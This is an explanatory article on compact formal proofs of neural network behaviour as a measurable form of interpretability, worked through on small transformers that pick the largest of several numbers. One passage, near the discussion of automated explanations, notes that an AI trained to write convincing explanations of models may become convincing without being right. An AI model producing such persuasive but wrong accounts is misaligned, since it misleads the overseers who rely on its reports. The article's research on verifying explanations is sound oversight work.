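# Compact formal proofs of neural network behavior as checkable interpretability

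## What is a compact proof of a model's behavior?

A compact proof of a model's behavior is a mathematical proof that a particular neural network achieves at least a stated level of performance, where checking the proof takes far less computation than running the network on every possible input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed the method on very small networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They worked out how these networks arrive at their answers, then used that explanation to reduce the number of cases the proof had to cover. An explanation that misses much of what happens inside the network leads to a long proof or a weak conclusion, so the proof's length and the strength of its conclusion can be used to judge the explanation.

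### Networks and interpretations

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs fit a set of examples, so engineers choose the training procedure, but nobody writes the algorithm the finished network carries out. The networks in this research are mostly transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer receives its input as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and may be whole numbers in a toy experiment. It represents each token as a list of numbers, and its layers add their results to these lists one after another. It then computes a score, called a logit, for each possible output token, and its answer is the token with the highest logit.

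Attention layers carry information from one position in the sequence to another. For each position, an attention layer divides 100% among the positions up to that point and mixes their contents in those proportions. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) layer handles each position separately. It multiplies the position's list of numbers by a matrix of weights, replaces every negative result with zero, and multiplies by another matrix. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and describes attention as mainly routing and combining information across tokens, while ReLU layers and their relatives often transform it or retrieve facts.

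Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover a model's algorithm from its weights. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal as an intelligible algorithm that faithfully simplifies the opaque details of the model. An interpretation is a claim about that algorithm. For a transformer that picks the largest of four numbers, the claim might be that attention goes mostly to the largest number and the rest of the network copies that number to the output.

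### Why a plausible interpretation leaves doubt

The usual check on such a claim is ablation. A researcher overwrites the parts of the network that the interpretation treats as unimportant, for instance with zeros or with their average values, and measures whether performance holds up. Causal scrubbing, from the nonprofit Redwood Research, is a more systematic test of the same kind. *Causal Scrubbing* treats an interpretation as a prediction about which of the network's intermediate values can be replaced with values from other inputs without changing its behavior. The test makes those replacements and measures the effect. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, built the test because all interpretability work has to establish how well an interpretation explains the phenomenon, and few people had worked on how to do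 that. Lawrence Chan, the lead author, later co-wrote the compact-proofs paper.

Without tests like these, people judge an explanation by whether it looks right to them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) still describes mechanistic interpretability as largely a qualitative science that relies more on evidence people have to judge than on mathematical principles. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives reason to doubt such judgments. It examines replacement networks, which researchers train to stand in for parts of a language model because their features are easier to label. Ladner and Althoff swapped one word of a sentence for a synonym and compared the twenty strongest features before and after. For one replacement network of the language model GPT-2, only 37% of the features on either list appeared on both, averaged over layers.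 Some of that instability may come from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next token on 21% of such one-word paraphrases.

An interpretation can also pass its tests and still be incomplete. Barez and colleagues point out that an analysis may find one real cause of a behavior and miss others, making it hard to tell whether that cause would be enough on its own.

Ablation and causal scrubbing also do not measure how much an interpretation explains, and this gap led to compact proofs. They measure faithfulness, which is how closely the interpretation matches what the model computes. In a February 2024 talk, *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross gave the extreme example of an "explanation" that consists of running the model and recording every step. This explanation is perfectly faithful but useless for most purposes.

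Causal scrubbing gives a perfect score to an interpretation that names the entire network as the important part. Jason Gross, who led the project, discussed possible fixes with Daniel Filan in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, a March 2025 episode of the podcast AXRP. One fix is to penalize interpretations for the number of parts they name, but then a single part labeled "run the whole network" scores best. Another is to ask for the shortest description of the network's behavior, but for a network that always finds the largest number, that description is "it computes the maximum", which leaves out how. Gross expects a probabilistic version of compact proofs to look a lot like causal scrubbing, but he objects that causal scrubbing has no good measure of length.

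### The theorem and its two parts

The standard example is a transformer that receives four whole numbers, each from 0 to 63, and has to output the largest. Each of the four positions has 64 possible values, so there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs.

The theorems of Gross and colleagues all have the same form. Let M be the network, t an input, l the right answer for that input, and D a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and right answers. Let f be a scoring function, which compares the right answer with the network's output and returns a number. The theorem is then

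E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b,

where E stands for the average over D. In words: over the stated distribution of inputs, the network's expected score is at least b. In the example, D gives every sequence the same probability, and f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the expected score is simply the accuracy. A proof with b = 0.9 would establish that the network answers at least 15,099,495 of the 16,777,216 sequences correctly. The template accepts any other score that someone can specify formally, and other distributions too, though a bound may weaken when the distribution moves far from the one its designer had in mind.

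A compact proof covers one trained set of weights and the whole distribution of inputs. Earlier formal verification of neural networks mostly established local robustness, meaning that small changes to a given input don't change the answer, and researchers derived the proofs from the network's architecture without considering what the trained weights do. Work in statistical learning theory bounds the performance of whatever a training procedure tends to produce.

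The proof has a part that a computer runs and a part that a person argues. The computer's part is the verifier, a program C that takes a model's weights and returns a number. The human part is the soundness argument, which establishes that for any weights M′ of the given architecture,

C(M′) ≤ E[f(l, M′(t))].

For any weights, the verifier C returns a number no higher than the model's true expected score. A complete proof of the bound b = C(M) for a model M consists of the soundness argument and a record of running C on M. In practice, Gross wrote the verifiers in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, and the soundness arguments on paper, so some gaps, such as rounding in the computer's arithmetic, have to be handled separately.

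The interpretation guides the design of the verifier by suggesting which quantities to compute and which to bound with little computation. The proof doesn't assume that the interpretation is correct, because the soundness argument has to hold for any weights, including those of a network that works in an entirely different way. For example, if a verifier designed around the idea that attention finds the largest number is run on an untrained network, it returns a low but valid bound for that network. A mistaken interpretation therefore makes the bound looser but not false. The verifier design and its soundness argument can also be reused across networks, and Gross and colleagues ran the same verifiers on 151 networks that they had trained from different random starting points.

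### What counts as the length

A person writes the soundness argument once, and it is short even compared with a list of the model's weights. Nearly all of the proof's length is the record of the verifier's computation, so Gross and colleagues use the size of that computation as the length of the proof. They report it as the number of arithmetic operations for particular networks, and as the rate at which that number grows with the size of the vocabulary, input or network. This measure works only if the time to check a proof is proportional to its length, which is true in most ordinary systems of formal logic. In systems where this is not true, one measures the checking time instead of the length of the written proof.

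A proof's length does not include the work of finding it. Gross's reason, in the AXRP interview, is that people do not normally count the time they spent studying something as part of their explanation of it. For example, several of the proofs use a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple pieces ordered by size. Computing the pieces takes some work, but a checker only needs to confirm that they have the required form and multiply back to the original matrix, and Gross and colleagues count only that confirmation. By the same rule, a proof could contain values that took months of computer time to find and still be compact.

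A compact proof must keep the computation short, even if the description of the network is long. The two lengths can differ widely, since a loop that runs a step a million times can be written in one line. Gross gives replacement networks as the opposite case. They can have more parameters than the layer they replace, which makes the description longer, but a checker may still have less to compute if only a few of their features are active on any one input.

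### From the empty proof to brute force

The empty proof is one extreme. No network's accuracy can be below 0%, so a verifier that ignores the weights and returns 0 satisfies the definition with almost no computation. Its bound is vacuous, meaning it gives no information about the network.

The brute-force proof is at the other end. The verifier runs the network on all 16,777,216 sequences and divides the number of correct answers by the total. The soundness argument takes one line, since the verifier's output is the accuracy by definition. This is feasible for four numbers, and Gross puts the running time at a minute or a minute and a half. But each additional number multiplies the work by at least 64. Five numbers give more than a billion sequences, and twenty give about 10³⁶. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible two-token inputs.

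An intermediate option is to run the network on some of the inputs and assume it gets the rest wrong. Running it on half of them, 8,388,608 sequences, proves an accuracy of at most 50%. Eight million correct answers on randomly chosen sequences would be strong statistical evidence that the network is nearly perfect, but they would leave a small chance of an unlucky sample, and a proof has to allow for an error on every unchecked input. If the checked inputs are ones the network gets right, the provable accuracy rises linearly with the number checked until it reaches the true accuracy, then stays flat. Choosing those inputs is part of finding the proof and doesn't count toward the work of checking it.

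The straight line is the baseline for proofs made without understanding how the network works. Gross and colleagues tested whether understanding the mechanism allows proofs above that line, which give a better bound for the same amount of checking.

A proof's position on such a chart depends on its length and its tightness, which is the bound divided by the true accuracy. If a network answers 99% of inputs correctly and a proof guarantees 66%, the tightness is two thirds. Neither number is very informative alone, because the empty proof is as short as possible and the brute-force proof is perfectly tight. One can instead compare the best tightness reached so far at each length.

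### Pessimal ablation

A proof improves on the baseline by treating many inputs as one case. The verifier sorts the inputs into groups, bounds the network's worst score in each group, and averages these bounds, weighted by each group's probability. The interpretation helps the verifier choose the groups by identifying which details of the input make little difference to the answer.

Those details are still in the weights, and the proof has to account for them. Gross and colleagues do this with pessimal ablation. Instead of replacing the unexplained parts of a model with zeros, averages or values from other inputs, as ordinary ablation does, it sets them to whatever values hurt performance most. If the model's answers are still correct with those values, they are also correct with the actual ones.

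In the four-number task, 515,201 sequences have 50 as their largest number. Suppose that on all of these, the parts of the network that the interpretation covers give the logit for 50 a lead of at least 6 over every other logit. Suppose also that the verifier can show that the rest of the network changes this lead by at most 4. (These logit values are invented for the example.) The lead is then at least 2, so the verifier can count all 515,201 sequences as correct without running any of them. If the best available limit were 7 instead of 4, the lead might fall to −1. The verifier would then have to count the whole group as wrong, and the bound would drop by about 3 percentage points, even though the network is the same and may well answer every one of these sequences correctly.

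The most harmful setting of the unexplained parts can differ from input to input, and a verifier that worked it out for each of the 16,777,216 sequences would save no computation. Gross and colleagues therefore replace real inputs with relaxed ones, which need not correspond to any possible sequence. A relaxed input might combine the most harmful effect of position with the most harmful effect of the tokens, even if no sequence produces both at once. The proof must show that every real input scores at least as well as some relaxed input that stands for it, and that a small set of extreme relaxed inputs includes the worst one. The verifier then checks only that set. This method is sound and takes little computation, but it makes the bound somewhat more pessimistic because it allows for combinations that never occur.

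### Guarantees, and a measure that is hard to game

Gross came to the subject from software verification. As a doctoral student, he was on the team that proved the correctness of encryption code for HTTPS, the protocol that secures web traffic. He also helps develop Coq, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, funded the project. Its founder, Paul Christiano, provided the initial support and research advice.

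The original aim was to have guarantees about models. A proof over the whole distribution covers the rare inputs on which a model behaves very badly, which testing on a sample can miss. But an accuracy bound is still a weak safety guarantee. A 95% bound in the four-number task allows up to 838,860 wrong answers and does not identify which inputs produce them. Filan raised this objection in the AXRP interview. Gross answered that because the proof divides the inputs into cases, one can weight the dangerous cases heavily, or demand no failures at all, without changing the proof strategy. He added that the resulting bounds might be much worse.

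Gross said in the interview that the project started as an effort to get proofs and then "sort of morphed" into a way to measure explanations. Proofs about large models were very hard to get, but interpretability researchers could already use lessons from the attempts about where their explanations fell short.

The main reason to measure the quality of explanations is that AI systems may write them. Gross opened his 2024 talk by asking what people would need to trust an automated pipeline for explaining models if artificial general intelligence arrived tomorrow. In the interview, he gave the example of OpenAI using one GPT model to describe the neurons in another. It is hard to know how far to trust such descriptions, and a system trained to produce convincing ones may learn to be convincing without being right. If the system has to provide a proof, an error in the reasoning makes the proof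 fail, and an empty explanation leads to a long proof or a loose bound. This assumes that a short proof with a tight bound requires a good explanation, which Gross and colleagues treated as a hypothesis to test.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) starts from the premise that a good understanding of a model should let one prove that the model performs well, and that a better understanding should make the proof shorter. Gross and coauthors applied this idea to small language models but got no useful bound for a whole model. They used the error terms that spoiled the proof to measure what their explanation had left out.

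## How was it proved that a small transformer finds the largest number?

Formal verification takes a lot of work, and few large pieces of software have gone through it, so Gross and colleagues tested compact proofs in the simplest setting they could find. The task, which they call Max-of-K, is to pick the largest of K whole numbers. Most of the study uses K = 4, the longest input for which they could run the brute-force proof, so they know the exact accuracy of every network that takes four numbers.

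### The network

The network is a transformer whose only layer is an attention layer. It has no ReLU layer and no layer normalization, a rescaling step found in most transformers. The attention layer has one head, so it computes one set of attention percentages per position, whereas language models run many heads in parallel. The network represents each of the 64 numbers in its vocabulary as a list of 32 numbers, and it has 8,320 weights.

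Each of the 151 networks trained for under an hour on one processor, using 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of all possible ones. Gross and colleagues report an average accuracy of 99.92% over all possible inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. An average network therefore gets about 13,000 sequences wrong.

### Three paths from input to output

The network gives its answer at the last position of the sequence. With only one layer, the 64 logits at that position are a sum of contributions that one can write out separately. Leaving out some small effects of position, the sum is

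logits = Σᵢ αᵢ · OV(tᵢ) + direct(t_last).

Here tᵢ is the number at position i, and αᵢ is the share of attention it receives. OV(tᵢ) is the list of 64 logit contributions that the attention layer would add if all attention went to tᵢ. The last term is the contribution of the last number in the sequence, which also reaches the output without passing through the attention layer.

The shares αᵢ come from a function called softmax. The network computes a score aᵢ for each position, raises e to the power of each score, and divides by the total:

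αᵢ = e^aᵢ / Σⱼ e^aⱼ.

The QK circuit (for "query" and "key") computes the attention scores, and the OV circuit (for "output" and "value") turns an attended number into logits. The remaining part is the direct path.

Multiplying the weight matrices along each path gives a 64-by-64 table. The QK table lists the attention score of every number for every possible last number. The OV table lists how much attending to each number adds to each output's logit, and the direct-path table lists how much the last number adds directly. Two smaller tables hold the effects of position, one on the attention scores and one on the logits.

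### Attend to larger numbers, then copy

In the interpretation, the QK circuit puts most of the attention on the largest number, and the OV circuit copies whatever number gets the attention.

The evidence for the first half comes from a singular value decomposition of the QK table, which splits the table into pieces whose sizes are called singular values. Averaged over the 151 networks, the first singular value is about 7,800 and the second about 13, so a single piece accounts for nearly the whole table. A table made of one piece has "rank one": each entry is a number for its row times a number for its column. The row numbers are almost identical (about 0.124 each, where a constant list would have 0.125), so the last number in the sequence has little influence on where the attention goes. The column numbers rise steadily with the size of the number being scored.

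After scaling, the attention score rises by about 1.236 each time a number increases by 1. Each number therefore receives about e^1.236, or 3.44, times as much attention as a number that is smaller by 1. In the sequence 50, 49, 10, 3, about 77% of the attention would go to 50 and nearly all the rest to 49. If the sequence contained 45 instead of 49, more than 99% would go to 50.

For the second half, Gross and colleagues looked at the diagonal of the OV table, which holds each number's contribution to its own logit. For numbers above about 7, the diagonal entry is the largest in its row, and the other entries are on average about 22 lower. The small numbers for which copying fails matter little, because only 2,401 of the 16,777,216 sequences consist entirely of numbers below 7. In his 2024 talk, Gross showed the output for the sequence 40, 62, 3, 0. The logit for 62 was 32.6, compared with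 16.8 for 61 and 0.6 for 63.

The other parts of the network contribute little. Entries in the direct-path table are typically about 2.5 in size. When the researchers set the effect of position on the attention scores to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

### From brute force to a budget

The brute-force proof uses none of this, and Gross and colleagues estimate its cost at about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, or 140 trillion.

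Gross told Filan in the AXRP interview that he looked for shorter proofs by first fixing a length and then working out what would fit within it. A proof that is "cubic in the vocabulary size" can involve an amount of work proportional to 64³, so it can treat every combination of three numbers as a separate case, such as the largest number, the last number and one other number from the sequence. A quadratic proof can do this only for pairs. For each part of the network, he then looked for the division into cases that captured the most variation within the limit.

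In every case, the verifier has to show that the right answer's logit is higher than the logit of each wrong output. Each logit is the sum of an attention part and a direct part, so the difference between two logits is too. The attention part of the difference is an average of the differences that the individual numbers would produce, weighted by how much attention each one gets.

### The cubic proof

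A weighted average can't be lower than its lowest member, so the simplest worst-case argument assumes that all the attention goes to the most harmful number in the sequence. This argument is valid, but it only proves that accuracy is at least 0%, because a network that gives no attention to the largest number can't identify it. A useful proof has to use the fact that softmax computes the attention weights from particular scores.

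Suppose that the largest number is 50, the last number is 20, and the two remaining positions hold x and y. Write w for a number's weight before division (e to the power of its score) and v for the lead it would produce alone. The attention part of the lead is then

(N + wₓvₓ + w_y v_y) / (D + wₓ + w_y),

where N and D collect the contributions of 50 and 20. Take invented values: N = 2,000, D = 100, wₓ = 10, vₓ = −5, w_y = 2 and v_y = −30. Both x and y favor the wrong output, but neither receives much attention. The lead can be compared with those of two simpler sequences, in which both free positions hold x or both hold y:

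| Free positions | Calculation | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| x and x | 1,900 / 120 | 15.8 |
| x and y | 1,890 / 112 | 16.9 |
| y and y | 1,880 / 104 | 18.1 |

The numerator of the mixed sequence is the average of the other two numerators, and its denominator is the average of the other two denominators. A fraction formed this way always lies between the other two fractions, as long as the denominators are positive. The direct path depends only on the last number, so it adds the same amount to all three leads. If the right answer leads in both of the simpler sequences, it must also lead in the mixed one, so the verifier never has to check x and y together.

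Gross and colleagues call a sequence pure if it contains at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last, and optionally one smaller number that fills all the remaining positions. The network is right on a given sequence if it is right on every pure sequence that has the same largest and last numbers and takes any other number from the given sequence. They call this property the convexity of softmax.

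The order of the numbers still has a small effect. Gross and colleagues prove that, when the positions are ranked by how much attention they attract, the worst order groups equal numbers together. This leaves two orders to check, one with the smaller number in the positions that attract the most attention and one with it in those that attract the least. The verifier calculates the effect of position on the logits as if the most harmful position received all the attention. No real sequence behaves like this, but the effect is so small that the assumption barely loosens the bound.

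The verifier then uses the checks that passed to count sequences. Suppose again that the largest number is 50 and the last number is 20. If exactly two of the other three positions hold numbers below 50, the verifier tests the 50 candidates from 0 to 49 one at a time. If all of them pass, it counts every way of filling the two positions with them as correct, which makes 3 × 50² = 7,500 sequences (the factor 3 is for the position of the 50). If only 45 pass, it counts 3 × 45² = 6,075 and treats the other 1,425 as wrong, although the network may answer many of them correctly.

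With four inputs there are 178,816 such cases to check. Gross and colleagues estimate that the whole computation takes about 2²⁵ operations, or 34 million, which is about four million times fewer than brute force needs. The average bound on accuracy is 95.3%. An early version of the proof, which Gross presented in a talk, had a bound of 98.4%, but the final version of the paper, posted in December 2024, gives the lower figure. Using the same 34 million operations to run the network on individual sequences would prove an accuracy of practically zero.

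The cubic proof makes little use of the interpretation. It relies on the division into three paths and the small effect of position, but not on larger numbers attracting more attention.

### Treating all small numbers as one

A sub-cubic proof can't treat each combination of largest number, last number and third number as a separate case, so it has to drop one of the three. The interpretation suggests dropping the third number, because any number well below the largest receives almost no attention.

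Gross and colleagues found that, in the network they studied most closely, the exact value of the second-largest number matters a great deal when it is close to the largest and hardly at all when it is further below. If all the attention goes to the largest number, the right answer leads every other output by at least 7 logits about 96% of the time. A smaller number that had all the attention could typically raise a wrong output by about 43 logits. When it is just one below the largest, it gets about a third as much attention as the largest, so it could raise a wrong output by about 13 logits, enough to overturn a lead of 7. That potential increase falls to about 1.1 logits at three below and about 0.3 at four below.

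The verifier uses a gap g and groups together all the numbers that are at least g below the largest. It then assumes a worst case that combines the most harmful OV contribution of any number in the group with the most attention that any of them could draw away, even if these come from different numbers. If the right answer still scores highest, the verifier counts as correct every sequence whose smaller numbers all come from the group. It counts a sequence as wrong if any smaller number is less than g below the largest.

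The best gap differs from case to case and is usually between 1 and 5. The researchers' unoptimized search for the gaps takes longer than the brute-force proof, but it doesn't count toward the proof's length, because the finished proof contains a table of gaps and the verifier only has to confirm that each one works. The researchers estimate that relying on the gaps leaves out about 6.9% of sequences.

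### The mean+diff trick

With the small numbers grouped, computing the lead for every combination would still take cubic time, because the lead is the sum of two parts that together depend on three numbers. The attention part depends on the largest number and the wrong output being compared, and the direct part depends on the last number and the same wrong output.

In general terms, the verifier needs a lower limit on f(x, y) + g(y, z) without going through all triples. The obvious method is to find the smallest value of each function separately and add them:

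min [f(x, y) + g(y, z)] ≥ min f(x, y) + min g(y, z).

This is valid but can be very loose, because the two minimums may occur at different values of y, and a real input has only one y.

The "mean+diff" trick repairs most of the damage. Let m(y) be the average of g(y, z) over all z. Adding m(y) to the first function and subtracting it from the second leaves the sum unchanged, so

min [f(x, y) + g(y, z)] ≥ min [f(x, y) + m(y)] + min [g(y, z) − m(y)].

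Each bracket on the right still involves only two variables, so the amount of computation stays quadratic. The part of g that depends on y is now in the same bracket as f, so the verifier uses the same y for both. It takes a separate worst case only for the leftover, g − m. If the absolute value of the leftover never exceeds ε, the result is within 2ε of the true minimum, whereas the error of the obvious method has no such limit.

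For a small example with invented numbers, let x be the largest number, y the wrong output and z the last number, with two possible values for each. The entries are the right answer's lead in logits:

| Wrong output | Attention part, f | Direct part, g | Average of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 or 10 | −5 or −4 | −4.5 |
| Q | 3 or 4 | 1 or 4 | 2.5 |

The true worst case is a lead of 4, which occurs for both outputs (9 − 5 and 3 + 1). The obvious method adds 3 from the row for Q to −5 from the row for P and gets −2, so the verifier would have to count these inputs as wrong. With mean+diff, the first bracket is at least 4.5 (for P, 9 − 4.5) and the leftover is at least −1.5 (for Q, 1 − 2.5). The bound is therefore 3, so the verifier can count the inputs as correct.

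The mean+diff trick suits these networks because the direct path mostly adds a bias toward larger outputs that barely depends on the last number. Averaging the path over last numbers therefore captures most of its effect. Gross and colleagues report an average bound of 70.2% for the basic sub-cubic proof, which takes about 2²¹ (two million) operations. Without mean+diff, the bound falls to 34.9% for about the same amount of computation.

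Any m(y) that depends only on y gives a valid bound, and some of the proofs use the first piece of a singular value decomposition instead of the average.

### Low-rank tables and the max row-diff trick

The basic sub-cubic proof still multiplies out the full tables. The QK table, for example, is the product of four matrices, and computing all its entries takes a number of operations proportional to V²d, where V is the vocabulary size (64 here) and d is the width of the network (32). One piece makes up nearly the whole table, so the verifier can compute that piece exactly and try to limit the rest using fewer operations.

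For attention, the limit has to cover the difference between two entries in the same row of the leftover table. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves the shares unchanged. The "max row-diff" trick bounds such differences for a product of two matrices A and B without multiplying them. The exact difference between columns i and j in row r is

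(AB)ᵣᵢ − (AB)ᵣⱼ = Σₖ Aᵣₖ (Bₖᵢ − Bₖⱼ).

No difference Bₖᵢ − Bₖⱼ can exceed the range of row k, its largest entry minus its smallest. The sum is therefore at most

Σₖ |Aᵣₖ| · (range of row k of B).

Suppose a row of A is (2, −1) and the rows of B are (3, 1, 0) and (5, 5, 4). The rows of B have ranges 3 and 1, so the limit is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. The actual product row is (1, −3, −4), where the largest difference is 5. The limit is too high because it is calculated from the worst pair of columns for each row of B separately, while a real comparison uses the same pair for all rows. However, the verifier computes each range only once and reuses it for every row of A. For a 64 × 32 matrix times a 32 × 64 matrix, this reduces the work from about 131,000 steps to about 4,000.

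When Gross and colleagues used a low-rank approximation for the attention scores, the average bound was 67.5%, slightly below the basic version's 70.2%. Approximating the direct path instead gave 63.3%, and approximating both gave 61.0%. These results depended on the max row-diff trick. With singular values alone, the bound fell to 28.4% for the attention scores and to about 0.0003% for the direct path, or about 57 of the 16,777,216 sequences.

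At this size, though, the low-rank proofs save no computation. Rounded to the nearest power of two, they take 2²¹ or 2²² operations, as many as the basic sub-cubic proof or slightly more. Their advantage is that the number of operations needed to check the attention scores and the direct path grows more slowly with the vocabulary, which has little effect with only 64 numbers and a width of 32.

### How 102 proof strategies arise

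The techniques can be combined in many ways, and Gross and colleagues tried the combinations systematically. A sub-cubic proof has to settle three things:

- how to bound the error in the attention scores, for which they had ten methods, ranging from computing the full table to applying the max row-diff trick repeatedly along the chain of matrices;
- how to bound the direct path, for which they had five methods;
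- whether to use mean+diff when adding the paths together.

This makes 10 × 5 × 2 = 100 sub-cubic strategies. The brute-force and cubic proofs bring the total to 102, and the researchers ran them on all 151 networks. The table gives average results for the main types:

| Proof | Average bound | Operations (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
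| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 34.9% | 2²¹ |
| Low-rank attention scores | 67.5% | 2²² |
| Low-rank direct path | 63.3% | 2²¹ |
| Low-rank attention scores and direct path | 61.0% | 2²¹ |
| Quadratic attention scores | 31.6% | 2²¹ |
| Quadratic attention scores and direct path | 28.3% | 2²¹ |

The two "quadratic" rows are for proofs that never multiply out the matrices behind the attention scores, even in part. Their bounds are much weaker because the proofs must allow for the worst case, in which the small leftover errors in each matrix reinforce one another.

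As the proofs go from brute force to cubic to sub-cubic, the verifier does less computation and relies on more of the interpretation, and the guarantee weakens. Going from brute force to the cubic proof cuts the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the bound by less than 5 percentage points. Going from the cubic proof to the basic sub-cubic proof cuts the computation by a factor of only about 16 and lowers the bound by 25 points.

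### Longer inputs

With four numbers, brute force is quick enough that the savings have little practical value. To see how the proofs cope with larger input spaces, Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks on longer sequences and, in one setting, on a vocabulary of 128 numbers. They could no longer compute the exact accuracy of these networks, but they estimated it from samples at 99.5% or more on average in every setting. The proof strategies carried over:

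| Inputs | Vocabulary | Brute-force operations | Cubic bound | Cubic operations | Sub-cubic bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 2⁴⁷ | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 70.2% |
| 5 | 64 | 2⁵⁴ | 94.1% | 2²⁶ | 70.5% |
| 10 | 64 | 2⁸⁶ | 91.4% | 2²⁸ | 67.4% |
| 10 | 128 | 2⁹⁶ | 88.2% | 2³¹ | 62.2% |
| 20 | 64 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 88.4% | 2²⁹ | 56.1% |

For twenty numbers, a brute-force proof would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly a billion trillion times the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The cubic proof guarantees an average accuracy of 88.4% and runs in under two minutes. It needs only about 16 times as much computation for twenty numbers as for four, because the computation grows with the square of the input length.

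The bounds weaken as the inputs get longer, partly because the verifier can't count any sequence containing a number that fails its check, and longer sequences are more likely to contain one. Suppose one candidate in fifty fails the check for the smaller numbers. If two positions are free, the verifier can still count (49/50)², or 96%, of the sequences in that group. If eighteen positions are free, it can count only (49/50)¹⁸, or 70%.

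These runs show that the method can handle input spaces too large to search exhaustively. Only the input grew, while the architecture and task stayed the same, so the runs aren't evidence that the method works for larger networks.

### The circuit that resisted compression

In the shortest proofs, the verifier checks the attention scores and the direct path with work proportional to V × d, roughly the number of weights involved. Gross and colleagues found no comparable shortcut for the OV circuit. All their sub-cubic proofs multiply out the full OV table, which takes work proportional to V² × d.

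The OV table is harder to simplify than the QK table because of what each one does. The QK table ranks numbers by size, which takes only one piece. The OV table has to send each of 64 numbers to its own output. A table that copied perfectly would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and it would decompose into 64 pieces of equal size, so a few of them could not approximate the whole table. The network cannot build such a table because it passes everything through lists of 32 numbers, which limits the OV table to 32 pieces. It still copies nearly all the numbers by keeping their diagonal entries larger than the other entries in the same row.

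Gross and colleagues can describe this result but not explain how the weights achieve it, and they say this is partly why they could not shorten the check. In his February 2024 talk, Gross listed a method for the OV circuit based on convex hulls (the smallest convex shapes that enclose a set of points) as work in progress, and the final version of the paper still describes the analysis as unfinished. Until someone finds such a shortcut, even the shortest useful proofs for these networks require computation that grows with the square of the vocabulary size.

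## Does a shorter proof show a deeper understanding?

Gross and colleagues understand the OV circuit least of any part of the Max-of-K networks, and they could not shorten the part of the proof that covers it. They count this as evidence that, in general, a short proof with a useful bound requires an understanding of how the network works, and that studying a short proof provides this understanding. If both are true, proof length measures the depth of an explanation, and nobody has to judge whether the explanation sounds right.

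In the AXRP interview, Gross said that finding a proof of reasonable size is "understanding-complete". He adapted the term from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if a method for solving it could also be used to solve every other problem in the class. On this view, no trick lets someone find a short proof without understanding. The paper makes the weaker claim that shorter proofs "seem to" require and provide understanding.

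The paper's example of the second direction is the direct path. The verifier can replace every row of its table with the average row while hardly changing the bound, so anyone studying the proof can tell that the last number makes little difference there.

### Counting what a proof leaves unexplained

To go beyond examples, Gross and colleagues use unexplained dimensionality to measure how much understanding a proof contains. This is the number of free parameters still needed to describe the model's behavior completely, assuming the network has the structure the proof is designed around. A lower number means the proof contains more understanding.

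The calculation splits a proof into white boxes and black boxes. In a white box, the proof uses some known structure, such as a table being nearly rank one. A black box is a computation that the verifier carries out case by case. Suppose a black box takes one of 64 tokens and returns two numbers. Nothing is known about how the outputs relate, so describing the function means listing two numbers for each token, which gives the box 2 × 64 = 128 free parameters. The unexplained dimensionality of the proof is the total number of free parameters in all its black boxes.

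The brute-force proof for four numbers treats the whole network as one black box. The network returns 64 logits for each of 64⁴ sequences, which gives 64⁵, or 2³⁰, free parameters (about a billion). The cubic proof splits the network into its paths but treats each path as a lookup table. Three of the tables are 64 by 64 and the two for position are 64 by 4, for a total of 12,800 entries, consistent with the reported figure of about 2¹⁴. The sub-cubic proofs have about 2¹² or 2¹³ free parameters.

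| Proof | Unexplained dimensions | Operations | Average bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2³⁰ | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2¹⁴ | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2¹³ | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 2¹³ | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Low-rank attention scores | 2¹² | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Low-rank attention scores, singular values only | 2¹² | 2²² | 28.4% |

The number of unexplained dimensions and the number of operations both fall from the first row to the third. Gross and colleagues describe this as a suggestive correlation between less understanding and longer proofs.

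### How much of the correlation is built in

Some of this correlation between proof length and unexplained dimensionality was inevitable. The verifier has to compute every entry of every black box, and each entry takes at least one operation, so a proof can never be shorter than its unexplained dimensionality. Both quantities come from the structure of the proof, and neither measures what anyone knows about the network. The paper credits Lawrence Chan with inventing the unexplained dimensionality measure and says it is meant to clarify the paper's takeaway, which is a more modest aim than testing it.

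Proof length and unexplained dimensionality are different quantities, though. When the input grows from four numbers to twenty, the cubic proof gets sixteen times as long, but its unexplained dimensionality stays at about 2¹⁴. We can therefore use length to compare two explanations of one network, but it is a poor guide across tasks of different sizes.

The trend also rests on fewer cases than the 102 proof strategies suggest. Because 100 of them are sub-cubic, the correlation in effect compares three kinds of proof, one of which uses no understanding at all. The sub-cubic types that the paper tabulates are all about equally long, which leaves little difference in length for understanding to explain. The proof with low-rank attention scores even goes against the trend, with fewer unexplained dimensions than the basic sub-cubic proof but slightly more operations. This reversal may mean little,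 because both figures are rounded to powers of two.

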